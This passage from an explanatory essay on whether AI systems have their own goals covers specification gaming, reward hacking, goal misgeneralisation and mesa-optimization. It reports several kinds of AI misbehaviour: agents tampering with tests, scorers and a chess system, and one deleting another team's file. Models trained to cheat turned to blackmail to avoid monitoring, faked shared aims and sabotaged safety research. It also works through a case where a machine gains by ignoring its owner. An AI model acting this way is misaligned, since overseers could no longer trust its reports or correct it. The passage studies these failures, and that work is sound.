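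Defenders of borrowed goals have answers too. Jaeger would say that an algorithm has only one frame of reference and cannot step outside it. Popa could treat any new goal as a sub-goal of the one the designers set. Either could add that any values the machine used to revise its goals must have come from its design or training. But people also revise their goals using values they learned from parents and teachers, and we don't usually conclude that the new goals belong to them.

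Totschnig conceded that the artificial agents of 2020 had fixed goals. A self-driving car could not doubt the point of driving, because it could learn only about road traffic. Today's language models cover a much wider domain, though their weights usually stay fixed while people use them.

An AI's makers can't expect it to change a wrong final goal they have given it if Bostrom is right, or to keep the right one if Totschnig is right.

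### Four senses of "one's own"

Much of this disagreement comes from the phrase "a goal of its own", which can mean at least four things:

- Origin: the goal came from the system itself, not from a maker or user.
- Benefit: the system is better off if it achieves the goal.
- Revision: the system could reconsider the goal and change it.
- Control: the goal guides what the system does.

A goal can be one's own in some of these senses and not in others:

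| Goal | Origin | Benefit | Revision | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bacterium swims towards food | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A warbler feeds the cuckoo chick in its nest | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| A clerk files an employer's papers | No | Only through wages | Yes | Yes |
| A smoker resolves to quit but never tries | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The survival robot guards the sleeper | No | No | Perhaps | Yes |
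| The survival robot joins another robot's mission | No | No | Perhaps | Yes |

Jaeger is mainly concerned with origin and benefit, Popa and Shea with origin, and Totschnig with revision. All of these could matter to whether we owe a machine anything, or whom we should blame for what it does. But someone who worries about alignment wants to know what a system will bring about, and for that only control is essential. If the survival robot leaves the capsule in a ditch to join another robot's mission, the sleeper will die whether or not the robot's new goal is original. Conversely, the smoker's resolution belongs to the smoker in every sense except control, so anyone who relied on it to predict the smoker's behaviour would be wrong.

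The worry could still be mistaken, because a machine might reliably pursue exactly what its makers intended. Whether it does depends on how they built and trained it, and we can't settle that by deciding whose goal it is.

A machine could protect itself without having any interests of its own. A defender might object that benefit matters to safety as well, because a machine with no stake in its own survival would have no reason to resist being switched off. Jaeger may well be right that machines have no intrinsic drive to preserve themselves. But the survival robot looks for energy and avoids damage because a broken robot can't protect the sleeper. These are instrumental goals, which it pursues only because they help with another one. Fourie, who also holds that an AI system's ends come from outside, regards self-preservation, resource acquisition and power-seeking as structural features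 that people will have to manage, not failures they can eliminate.

Giving a machine its goal doesn't guarantee the power to change it later, although the word "borrowed" may also suggest that the lender can take the goal back. Often the goal can be changed, as when someone enters a new destination for the pavement robot. But the sleeper who gave the survival robot its goal can do nothing about it until 2401.

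## How a stated objective can miss the purpose behind it

The sleeper can't correct the survival robot until 2401, so its goal has to be right at the start. Wiener made the same point in 1960 about machines that act too fast for people to interrupt. He wrote that anyone who uses one had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really ...".

One of Wiener's examples is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its unsold stock may bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

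His other example is a learning machine that helps decide when to launch missiles. It could not learn from real nuclear wars, because enough of them to teach it anything would probably wipe out humanity. Its designers would have to train it on war games, which need rules for deciding who has won. If those rules leave out something the country cares about, the machine may find a policy that wins under the rules but sacrifices everything else, including national survival.

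Wiener compared both cases to stories in which magic takes a wish literally. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200, and his son's employer pays him exactly that after machinery kills the son. The father did want £200, but he didn't think to add that he wanted his son to live, because no human listener would have needed telling. Wiener expected this kind of trouble wherever people and machines work towards a common purpose that the people have only partly communicated.

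### The bottle factory in numbers

Suppose that customers will buy 1,000 bottles a month at a price of 1 each, and that each bottle costs 0.6 to make. The intended purpose is profit, but the specified objective is output. If the factory makes q bottles, then

score = q

profit = min(q, 1,000) − 0.6q

where min(q, 1,000) is the number sold, which is the smaller of output and demand.

| Bottles made (the score) | Revenue | Cost | Profit |
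|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 300 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 600 | 400 |
| 1,500 | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 | −200 |

Each of the first 1,000 bottles adds 0.4 to the owner's profit, and each bottle after that reduces it by 0.6. Making 2,000 bottles instead of 1,000 therefore doubles the score but turns a profit of 400 into a loss of 200.

The owner may have had good reasons for choosing output as the target. If the old machinery could never make more than 900 bottles a month, the factory's records would show profit rising whenever output rose. That relationship was real, but it held only up to 900 bottles a month.

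This is an instance of Goodhart's law. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once governments rely on them to control the economy. The popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

The factory example shows one way that harder optimisation can widen the gap between a score and its purpose. A controller that can push output only to 1,200 leaves the owner with a disappointing profit of 280. A better controller reaches 2,000 and leaves the owner poorer. In his later book *God and Golem, Inc*, Wiener defined a learning system as one that adjusts its method to improve its performance by some criterion of merit. By that definition, with output as the criterion, the better controller has learned more.

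A more powerful optimiser may also find ways to score well that a weaker one would miss. Suppose a developer asks a coding system to repair a program and scores it by how many of ten automated tests the program passes. The best genuine repair it can find passes eight. A system that tries only small edits will return that repair, but one that searches more widely may find a program that stores the ten expected answers. That program passes every test but is useless for any other input.

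Neither effect is inevitable. If the factory were scored on profit, the owner would want the best optimiser available. If customers would buy 10,000 bottles and the factory could make only 2,000, output would work well enough as a target. The danger depends on whether the optimiser can raise the score in ways that don't serve the purpose, and the people who choose the score often can't tell whether it can.

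### Gaming the score

Specification gaming is scoring well on a stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose. AI researchers more often call it reward hacking. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) attributes it to developers rewarding proxies for what they want, such as high user ratings in place of helpful conversation, or passed tests in place of working code. Rogero wrote the survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares also work, so it may lean towards alarming examples.

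In the best-known early case, OpenAI researchers in 2016 trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that awards points for hitting targets along the course, not for completing it. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, hitting the same targets each time they reappeared. It outscored human players this way without ever finishing the race.

Having a person judge the result doesn't necessarily help. In another early case that Rogero recounts, a simulated claw was supposed to grab a ball, and a human observer decided whether it had succeeded. The claw learned to hover in front of the ball, where it appeared to the observer to be holding it. It met the specified objective, which was the observer's approval, without grabbing the ball.

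A score can also reward something its designers didn't intend. In early 2026, several versions of ChatGPT began mentioning goblins and gremlins far too often. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward model, a network that scores answers during training, which the company had built to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. Answers that mentioned mischievous creatures happened to score higher than similar answers that didn't, so training made them more common. OpenAI then used some of these answers to train further models, which spread the habit. The result was harmless, but the developers learned what their score rewarded only after training models on it.

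Today's language-model agents have many more options than a boat in a lagoon. According to Rogero, they write code that only produces the answers a test expects, or they interfere with the test. When developers block one method, agents often look for another.

### How often models cheat

In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker that includes a test of reward hacking. The test covers 20 models and records the share of runs in which each one cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report on the launch, includes the models at the bottom of the ranking.

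| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google DeepMind) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) defines cheating to include tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary the agent should respect, and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. In one run, an agent whose job was to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. The margins of error are wide enough that the order near the top could easily change. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 4.1%, with a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8%.

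The difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large to be chance. Every model faced the same scenarios, so an exploitable task isn't enough to make a model cheat. How developers train a model evidently matters a great deal.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar conclusion from tests of hacking skill, in which a model must find a hidden string of characters without leaving the task's permitted scope. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model in the analysis tried to cheat at least some of the time. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) lists rates of 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. When AISI questioned models afterwards, they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules, because they often described the forbidden action as allowed.

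Writing the missing rule into the instructions can reduce cheating without eliminating it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. With no warning, the average pass rate was 41.5%, but 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, and models solved only 26.1% of tasks legitimately. Kouremetis then told the models not to search the internet for the answer, and in a harsher version listed further prohibited actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still produced passes by cheating under the harshest prompt, and in four the warnings made cheating more common. Cheating also shifted from searching the web towards probing the systems that ran the test.

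Clearer instructions can help considerably, but they don't always. In a 2025 experiment that Rogero cites, the independent evaluator METR found reward hacking in 80% of runs with a task's original prompt. When METR added a request to use only methods the task's designer had probably intended, the rate rose to 95%.

These percentages aren't comparable across studies, which use different tasks and count different things as cheating. They also depend on how cheating is detected. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases. NIST, the US standards agency, similarly warns that its counts reflect what its transcript-analysis tool detected and are not an absolute claim about any model.

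Evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more, as Goodhart's law might seem to imply. Of three studies Rogero compares, two found more cheating among more capable models, except for GPT models in one and Claude models in the other, and the third found less. AISI also found no clear trend. This doesn't contradict the bottle factory example, where only the controller's ability to raise output improved. A more capable language model may also be better at working out what people meant, and its developers may have trained it harder against cheating. Each instance of cheating could still be more serious, because a more capable model can find methods that are more damaging or harder to detect.

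### Russell's diagnosis

Stuart Russell thinks the fault lies in how engineers set up the problem. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he describes what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and judge it by how well it achieves that objective. This works while machines are weak, because people can switch them off, correct the objective and try again. It is dangerous with powerful machines, because nobody can write down everything people care about.

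Russell's favourite illustration is King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and then couldn't eat. *AI's 'King Midas' problem* (Walsh and Osborne, 2026) applies the name to a poorly thought-out prompt given to an advanced AI. Russell has also explained, more technically, that when a score depends on only some of the things an optimiser can affect, the optimiser will often push the others to extreme values. The bottle factory's score depends on output, so unsold stock can pile up without limit.

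His remedy is to stop giving machines objectives that they treat as certain. He proposes three principles for designing them:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences.
2. The machine starts out uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. Its main evidence about them is human behaviour.

A machine built this way has a reason to consult people. Suppose the factory could make a second batch of 1,000 bottles, which will sell only if a supermarket has placed an order. The batch would earn 400 if it sells and lose 600 if it doesn't. The owner knows about the order, but the controller thinks the chance of one is 0.9. If it makes the batch without asking, the expected profit is

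0.9 × 400 − 0.1 × 600 = 300

If it asks first, the owner will say yes when there is an order and no when there isn't, so the expected profit is

0.9 × 400 + 0.1 × 0 = 360

Asking is better even though the controller is fairly confident. More generally, if U is an action's value to the person, letting the person decide is worth the average of max(U, 0), because a well-informed person will veto the action whenever U is negative. That average is never lower than the value of acting without asking or of doing nothing. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues used the same reasoning in 2017 to show when a machine would let a person switch it off. A controller that is certain the batch is worth 400 gains nothing by asking, and if asking takes time, it has a reason not to ask.

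The result depends on the owner being right. Suppose he answers wrongly a fifth of the time, whether or not there is an order. The value of asking becomes

0.9 × 0.8 × 400 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 600 = 276

which is less than the 300 from going ahead. A machine that thinks its owner makes mistakes may therefore do better, by its own estimate, to ignore him. Sometimes it would be right, but an owner who wants to keep control needs it to listen when its estimate is wrong.

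The third principle also requires designers to give the machine an assumption about how behaviour relates to preferences. If they assume that people always do what they prefer, the machine will infer that a smoker who resolves to quit but never tries doesn't want to quit. People also want different things, so designers have to decide whose preferences count and how much. Russell's proposal therefore has designers specify how the machine should learn what people want, instead of listing those wants themselves. This is probably an improvement, since the machine can go on learning after its makers have finished, but they can still get the rules for learning wrong.

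Current practice follows the proposal only partly. When developers train a reward model on people's judgements, they learn the objective from human behaviour. But they often then hold the reward model fixed and optimise a language model against it, which brings back the conditions for Goodhart's law.

### Doing what the instructions said

A defender of the function argument can accept all of this, because the bottle factory did make bottles and the boat did score points. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment by Palisade Research in which language models had to beat Stockfish, a chess program far too strong for them. OpenAI's o3 never won a normal game, but in 88% of its runs it tampered with the system running the game. Ward comments that "nothing malfunctioned." The models pursued the objective they had been given, by a route people hadn't meant to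 leave open. Samuel could have said the same of Wiener's factory, which produced the output its owner asked for.

The defence changes what "function" means. If the factory controller's function is what the owner wanted, namely profit, then maximum output is a goal beyond its function. The defender can avoid this by saying that its function is what the owner actually specified. The conclusion then holds, but it is no longer reassuring, because a machine that follows its specification exactly can still bankrupt its owner.

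Explicit prohibitions make the defence harder. A model that searches the web for an answer after Kouremetis has told it not to is disobeying its instructions. The defender can still appeal to the other specified objective, the score used in training. If training rewarded correct answers however the model got them, the model may be doing what earned a high score in training and giving the later instruction too little weight. But this reply assumes that a trained system pursues whatever its training rewarded, and a learned goal can also differ from the training score.

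## How training can produce a goal nobody specified

A system can learn a goal its makers didn't want even when the training score is exactly right. Training keeps whatever weights do well on the cases it covers. If two goals would lead to the same actions in all of those cases, they get the same score, and the system may learn either. The makers may not find out which until the system meets a case where the goals call for different actions. If it then keeps its abilities but uses them for the unwanted goal, researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. This differs from the case of Wiener's bottle factory, whose owner asked for the wrong thing.

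### Two policies that agree until the coin moves

The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and has to reach a coin without running into monsters or lava. In the version researchers use to study goals, the coin is at the right end of every training level, so a player who wants the coin and one who just wants to go right do the same things.

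A corridor of five squares, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, is enough to show the problem. The agent starts on square 3. It earns 1 point for reaching the coin, which ends the run. If a is the agent's square and c is the coin's square, two possible policies are:

coin policy: go right if c > a, go left if c < a

right policy: go right, whatever c is

In training, the coin is always on square 5. The agent wanders at first, so it may find itself on any square from 1 to 4, but c is greater than a on all of them. The two policies therefore agree in every training state and differ in some of the states that arise when somebody moves the coin:

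| Agent's square | Coin's square | When this occurs | Coin policy | Right policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 or 4 | 5 | Training and test | Right | Right |
| 3 | 4 | Test only | Right | Right |
| 3 | 2 | Test only | Left | Right |
| 3 | 1 | Test only | Left | Right |

Both policies score 1 on every training run. If the coin is equally likely to be on square 1, 2, 4 or 5 in the test, the coin policy still averages 1, but the right policy averages 0.5 because half the time it ends up pushing against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it.

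Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, state the general condition. Let R be the intended reward and R′ some other reward, and write π_R for a policy that does as well as possible by R. A trained policy π misgeneralises if

in training: π ≈ π_R′ ≈ π_R

in the test: π ≈ π_R′, but π is not close to π_R

When two policies earn the same reward, the reward doesn't determine which one training produces. According to *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), the outcome depends on which patterns the network learns most easily and on chance, such as its random starting weights.

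A little variety in training can break the tie. Suppose that in 2% of training levels the coin is equally likely to be on square 1, 2, 4 or 5. The right policy misses it in half of those, so its average score falls to

0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.99

while the coin policy still scores 1. That is a small difference, but over many thousands of levels it gives training a steady push towards the coin policy.

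### Moving the coin in the real game

Langosco, Koch and colleagues ran the experiment in the full game in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained a neural network for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, with 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. Then they tested the agent with the coin in random places. It still got past obstacles and enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agent do much better, and more randomness helped further.

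"Run to the end" is still ambiguous, since the agent might have been heading for the wall there. To test this, the team made the wall passable. The agent reached it 114 times, and every time it went through and kept going right.

The training method used two components, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was just short of the wall, and seeing a coin made no discernible difference to them. So training on one reward had given each component a different substitute for the coin.

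Armstrong and colleagues repeated the basic experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a crude program that only cycled through moving right, jumping right and dropping right got it in 55.50%. The trained agent was apparently picking up coins that happened to be on its way, and its small advantage may have come from dodging monsters.

They also tried to fix the problem. Their algorithm compared images from the new levels, without any rewards, with what it had seen in training. It proposed two candidate objectives, which amounted to getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end. A person picked the first, which supplied information that 100,000 correctly scored levels had not, and further training raised the agent's success rate to 71.70%. Their explanation of the problem is more convincing than the fix, which outsiders can't easily check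 because the algorithm is proprietary and some of the researchers work for a company, Aligned AI.

An agent can learn an unintended goal even if it doesn't perfectly match the intended one in training. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze, and afterwards it went to that corner wherever the cheese was. The team then trained agents with the cheese placed at random in a region around the corner. Going to the corner no longer always led to the cheese, but the agents still used location as a guide unless the region was quite large. Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour substitute goals that are easier to learn than the real objective, perhaps because they depend on simpler features or come up more often.

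### Failing competently

A trained system can also fail in new conditions by losing its ability to act competently. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know. In training, it learned to follow an expert bot that visited them in the correct order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place. When they replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully past every obstacle and lost points at sphere after sphere, scoring worse than if it had stood still.

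The same thing can happen without any reward. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights, ten example dialogues in which a computer asks for the values of two unknown letters in an expression and then evaluates it. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, Gopher replied, "What's 6?" It gave the right answer once it was told, so it could do the arithmetic. It had apparently learned to ask at least one question before answering.

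Shah and colleagues count a model's behaviour in a new setting as goal misgeneralisation only if the model could do the intended task there and its behaviour fits some other goal instead. Their definition doesn't require the model to represent that goal internally or desire to reach it, so it concerns wanting only in the thin sense.

The coin runner is a hard case for the function argument, and one that Samuel's word "subsidiary" left open. In the training levels, going right served the programmers' intention that the agent should get the coin, but it serves nothing they intended once the coin moves. A defender can reply that the programmers did specify "go right", because they put the coin on the right in every level. They certainly caused the agent to go right, and Langosco and colleagues did so on purpose, to study the failure. But a programmer who had never thought about the coin's position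 would have got the same agent from the same levels. The scoring rule would also have been correct on the new levels, but training never applied it to them.

### Base objectives and learned ones

Some of the vocabulary for this problem comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper distinguishes a system's purpose, which is what people or a training process optimised it to do, from its goal, which is what the system itself optimises for. A bottle cap has the purpose of keeping water in a bottle, but it has no goal, because only its designer searched for a good way to keep the water in.

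Training is a search too. It looks for weights that score well on the objective programmers specify, which Hubinger and colleagues call the base objective. The network it finds may be like the bottle cap, with no objective of its own. But it could also search through possible plans and pick the one that scores best on some objective represented inside it. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below", and its internal objective the mesa-objective. Nobody writes the mesa-objective, which is whatever criterion led to good results in training.

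"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of an agent that learns to find doors in mazes where every door is red. The base objective, which is the one used in training, gives 1 point for reaching a door. An agent whose own goal is to reach something red will score equally well in these mazes, but in a maze with blue doors and other objects that are red, it will go to the red objects instead of the doors.

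AI developers therefore have two separate jobs. Outer alignment means getting the base objective to match what people want, and inner alignment means getting the learned objective to match the base objective. The bottle factory was a failure of outer alignment, and the door-finder was a failure of inner alignment.

Hubinger and colleagues also point out that once training is over, a system's actions no longer depend on the base objective. The score shaped the weights during training, but the weights then determine what the system does, even if nothing is scored again. This is a problem for anyone who expects a machine's function to guide its behavior, because the function can affect a trained machine only through its weights.

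Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer strictly, and the coin runner may not meet their definition. Langosco and colleagues say their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimization. An agent can misgeneralise without containing a planner. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that the conditions under which training produces planners were very poorly understood.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo similarly distinguishes an agent's design objectives, which people or evolution selected it to do well at, from the goals the agent itself wants to achieve. Ants help sustain complicated societies without understanding what a society is. In the same way, a system might trade shares very well, and gain power by doing so, without having power as its goal. Ngo treats agency as a matter of degree along several dimensions, such as planning, coherence and the scale of the outcomes an agent cares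 about, and doesn't require a built-in search. On this account, a machine can perform its function extremely well while having hardly any goals.

### Whether training teaches a system to seek reward

Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reinforcement learning need not produce a system that wants reward. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts trash in a bin. Each press makes the robot more likely to repeat what it just did, so training strengthens whatever led to the trash going in, such as recognising trash and picking it up. If no calculation about the button contributed to those actions, the press has no such calculation to strengthen.

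Turner gives a test for whether a system seeks reward. Such a system would reliably choose getting reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without getting reward. Most people would expect a trash-collecting robot not to choose this way if they thought of reward as something that had happened to the robot, rather than as a treat it had received.

Turner answers the objection that training selects systems for getting a lot of reward by arguing that it selects equally for everything that goes along with reward in training. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a certain place, and that place is the only red thing around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red things.

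The agent that followed the wrong bot is a small piece of evidence for Turner's view. It received its past reward as an input, but kept following the bot as its score fell. An agent seeking reward should have tried something else, although this one may never have learned to use that input.

If Turner is right, a defender of the function argument can't assume that a trained system will at least pursue the score. But Turner's argument would also rule out the frightening possibility that every sufficiently clever system ends up seizing control of its own reward button.

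The essay is about methods that adjust an agent's choices directly, without teaching it to predict their consequences, and its main examples are robots. Language models, by contrast, have already read about rewards and AI systems that pursue them before reinforcement learning begins. Turner has since accepted that this makes reward-seeking more likely than the essay suggested, but he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously. Cheating on a coding test is not conclusive evidence that an agent cares about the reward, because it may simply have learned to make tests pass.

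### The comparison with evolution

The best-known argument that training will produce unintended goals compares training with evolution. In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares observe that prehistoric people who wanted hot meals, sharper axes and attractive mates left more descendants. Evolution produced a separate desire for hot meals, rather than a single drive to have descendants that would lead people to seek meals as a means to that end. For a long time this made little difference, but people eventually became clever enough to invent birth control, which let them pursue mates without having descendants.

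Natural selection favored animals that left descendants, but the animals came to want meals and mates, much as the agent trained to get the coin learned to go right. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* that AI developers are in the position of natural selection, not of an engineer who designs a machine from first principles.

The comparison with evolution requires only a process that keeps some designs and discards others by a consistent standard, and evolution does this whether or not anyone intended the result. Some critics correctly object that evolution isn't trying to do anything and so can't have failed, but this does little to weaken the comparison.

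A better objection is that developers are more like breeders. A breeder knows what the dogs are for and chooses which to breed accordingly, and sheepdogs are generally very good at herding sheep. Developers also test their models, see what went wrong and train again. This suggests that they can get much closer to what they want than the comparison with evolution implies. Success isn't guaranteed, because developers, like breeders, can select only on behaviour they observe.

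The researcher Quintin Pope raises a more technical difficulty in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* Evolution changed genes, and genes set up a brain that did most of its learning within one lifetime. That learning was lost when the person died. People's abilities grew rapidly once they could pass a lot of knowledge on to their successors. AI training doesn't have this flaw, because it adjusts one large model and keeps what the model learns.

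Pope argues against the "sharp left turn", a predicted jump in AI abilities that good behaviour would not keep up with. The objection makes human history poor evidence for such a jump. It has less force against the more modest claim that a process can select for one thing and produce a creature that wants another. Turner also accepts that claim, and uses it to argue that training for reward need not produce reward-seekers.

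Hubinger and colleagues also use the comparison, but say in a footnote that they don't expect it to survive close scrutiny. They call it an evocative analogy and, to some extent, an existence proof, which seems about right. One example from biology can show that such a gap is possible, but not how often training will produce one or how wide it will be. The coin game shows the possibility more directly, with an actual neural network. Evolution also gives us a reason to think the gap could widen as a creature becomes more capable, but the comparison is weakest here. Our ancestors couldn't be told what evolution was selecting for, whereas a developer can explain a task to a language model in plain English. A model that understands the explanation still won't necessarily act on it.

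### Narrow training with broad effects

Language models offer stranger cases than the coin runner, because training on one narrow task can change their behaviour far beyond that task. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. In each task, a user asked for help and the example answer contained a security flaw that it didn't mention. As the researchers expected, the trained model wrote insecure code, with security flaws in over 80% of its code on new tasks.

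But the model had also changed in other ways. Its answers included claims that AIs should enslave humans, praise for Nazi ideology and harmful advice in reply to innocent questions. On a set of questions chosen by the researchers, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50% for the more capable GPT-4.1. Because the questions were selected and another model judged the answers, these figures don't show how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary use.

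In the control experiments, training on secure code didn't have this effect. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance for a lesson on security. The insecure code was identical, so its content can't explain the difference. Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the intention the answers seem to reveal. A model that learns to add flaws to a user's program without disclosing them may be learning to act like someone who would do that, and such a person would probably give bad advice too.

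The same researchers got a similar result from lists of numbers. They told GPT-4o to be evil and had it continue number sequences, which often included numbers such as 666. They then removed the instruction and trained a fresh copy of the model on the sequences. That copy also gave misaligned answers, especially to questions formatted like the training data.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that cheating can have the same effect. They trained models by reinforcement learning on coding tasks with exploitable tests. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that learned to cheat also began to reason about harmful goals, pretend to share their developers' aims and sabotage safety research. The most reliable remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated, but the other misconduct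 didn't follow. This method, called inoculation prompting, resembles Betley and colleagues' control in which the user had asked for insecure code.

Jose and Stastny replicated the result on Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests and told the model about ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests could run. Then they tested it in other scenarios. In one, it could use blackmail to stop the installation of a system that would monitor it. In another, it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules in order to expand its own role. On their combined measure, models that had learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36, clearly worse than models that hadn't. When the training prompt included a line describing reward hacking as "aligned behavior in this case", the scores were close to those of models that had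 never cheated.

They then tried to instill the same idea before the model learned to cheat, by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws in their tests. Judging by the model's answers, which favored cheating and defended that view when challenged, this worked. But after the model learned to cheat, its misalignment scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than without the documents. Its answers about cheating were therefore a poor predictor of how learning to cheat would affect it.

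The evidence for inoculation prompting is promising but unsettled. Jose and Stastny cite another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, that found no measurable benefit. Anthropic says in a separate post that it may be hard to pick effective prompts in advance and that longer training sometimes weakens the effect.

All of this is good evidence that training can give a model tendencies that nobody specified, but it doesn't establish that those tendencies are goals. Betley and colleagues describe the harmful behaviour they found as diffuse and "non-goal-directed", and distinguish it from goal misgeneralisation. A model that insults humanity in one answer and recommends a crime in the next isn't obviously pursuing a goal.

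### Goals or loose habits

Perhaps most of what training produces is like this, a collection of habits triggered by certain situations and not aimed at any single outcome. Another of Langosco and colleagues' games supports this view. An agent earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, even though half were useless.

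The agent seemed to have learned a reflex to head for anything that looked like a key, rather than a desire to own keys. The corner of the screen showed the keys it already held, and occasionally the agent spent the rest of a run trying to reach them. An agent that wanted to own keys would have no reason to chase the ones it had.

Even Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect disaster from AI, guess that today's AIs are acquiring "strange impulses and instincts", rather like a squirrel's. Soares has written elsewhere that the first artificial minds will probably be a mess of loosely connected parts, and will become more unified only as they grow far more capable.

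Habits and goals differ in degree. The coin runner didn't repeat a fixed series of moves. It found its way through levels it had never seen, and by the thin definition, going right was its goal. But it probably couldn't have coped if somebody had swapped its controls. Whether we call going right a habit or a goal hardly matters to the function argument, because it wasn't part of the runner's function in either case.

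It matters much more for arguments about catastrophe. A reflex for going right gives an agent no reason to hide its intentions or resist being switched off. Those dangers require a system that pursues some outcome over a long period and works out what would help. Yudkowsky and Soares think developers will push AI in this direction anyway, because work such as curing cancer probably takes persistence and planning. Ngo agrees that useful work may reward these traits, but thinks they have to be developed in training, so a system trained mainly to answer questions might become very intelligent without them.

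In the meantime, makers can reduce the risk by varying their training cases, such as by placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels. But those levels helped because somebody had already thought of "go right" as a possible substitute for "get the coin". It is much harder to design a level that exposes a substitute nobody has thought of.

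## Whether one function means one goal

Programmers write both a classical chess engine's rule for judging positions and its procedure for searching for moves. The engine isn't trained, so it can't pick up a stray goal from training as the coin runner did. If the function argument is right about any capable machine, it should be right about this one.

### A machine that can only play chess

A simple engine counts 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, with small adjustments for things like an exposed king. Its evaluation of a position, E, is its own total minus its opponent's. To choose a move, it goes through each of its legal moves m and each legal reply r, and picks the move whose worst outcome is best:

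chosen move = the m with the highest value of min E(m, r), where the minimum is over all replies r

Suppose the two sides are level. The engine can take a knight, which exposes its queen to capture, or it can safely push a pawn. Taking the knight leads at worst to a score of 3 − 9 = −6, and pushing the pawn leads at worst to 0, so the engine pushes the pawn. Strong engines look many moves further ahead and add dozens of refinements. Stockfish worked roughly like this until 2020, when its developers began using a neural network to judge positions.

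Such an engine will never bribe an opponent or stop anybody unplugging it. A defender of the function argument can say that this is because people built it to play chess. But that function doesn't rule out goals that make the engine lose. If a programmer types 30 instead of 3 as the value of a bishop, the engine's function is still to win games, but it will give up its queen to keep a bishop, whoever the opponent is, and it will lose. Even so, no number the programmer could type would make it stop anybody unplugging it.

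The way the engine works rules that out. It runs a fixed search that applies a fixed rule, and it can act only by outputting a legal move. Its model of the world contains a board, pieces and the rules of chess, but no power supply and no opponent who might be tired.

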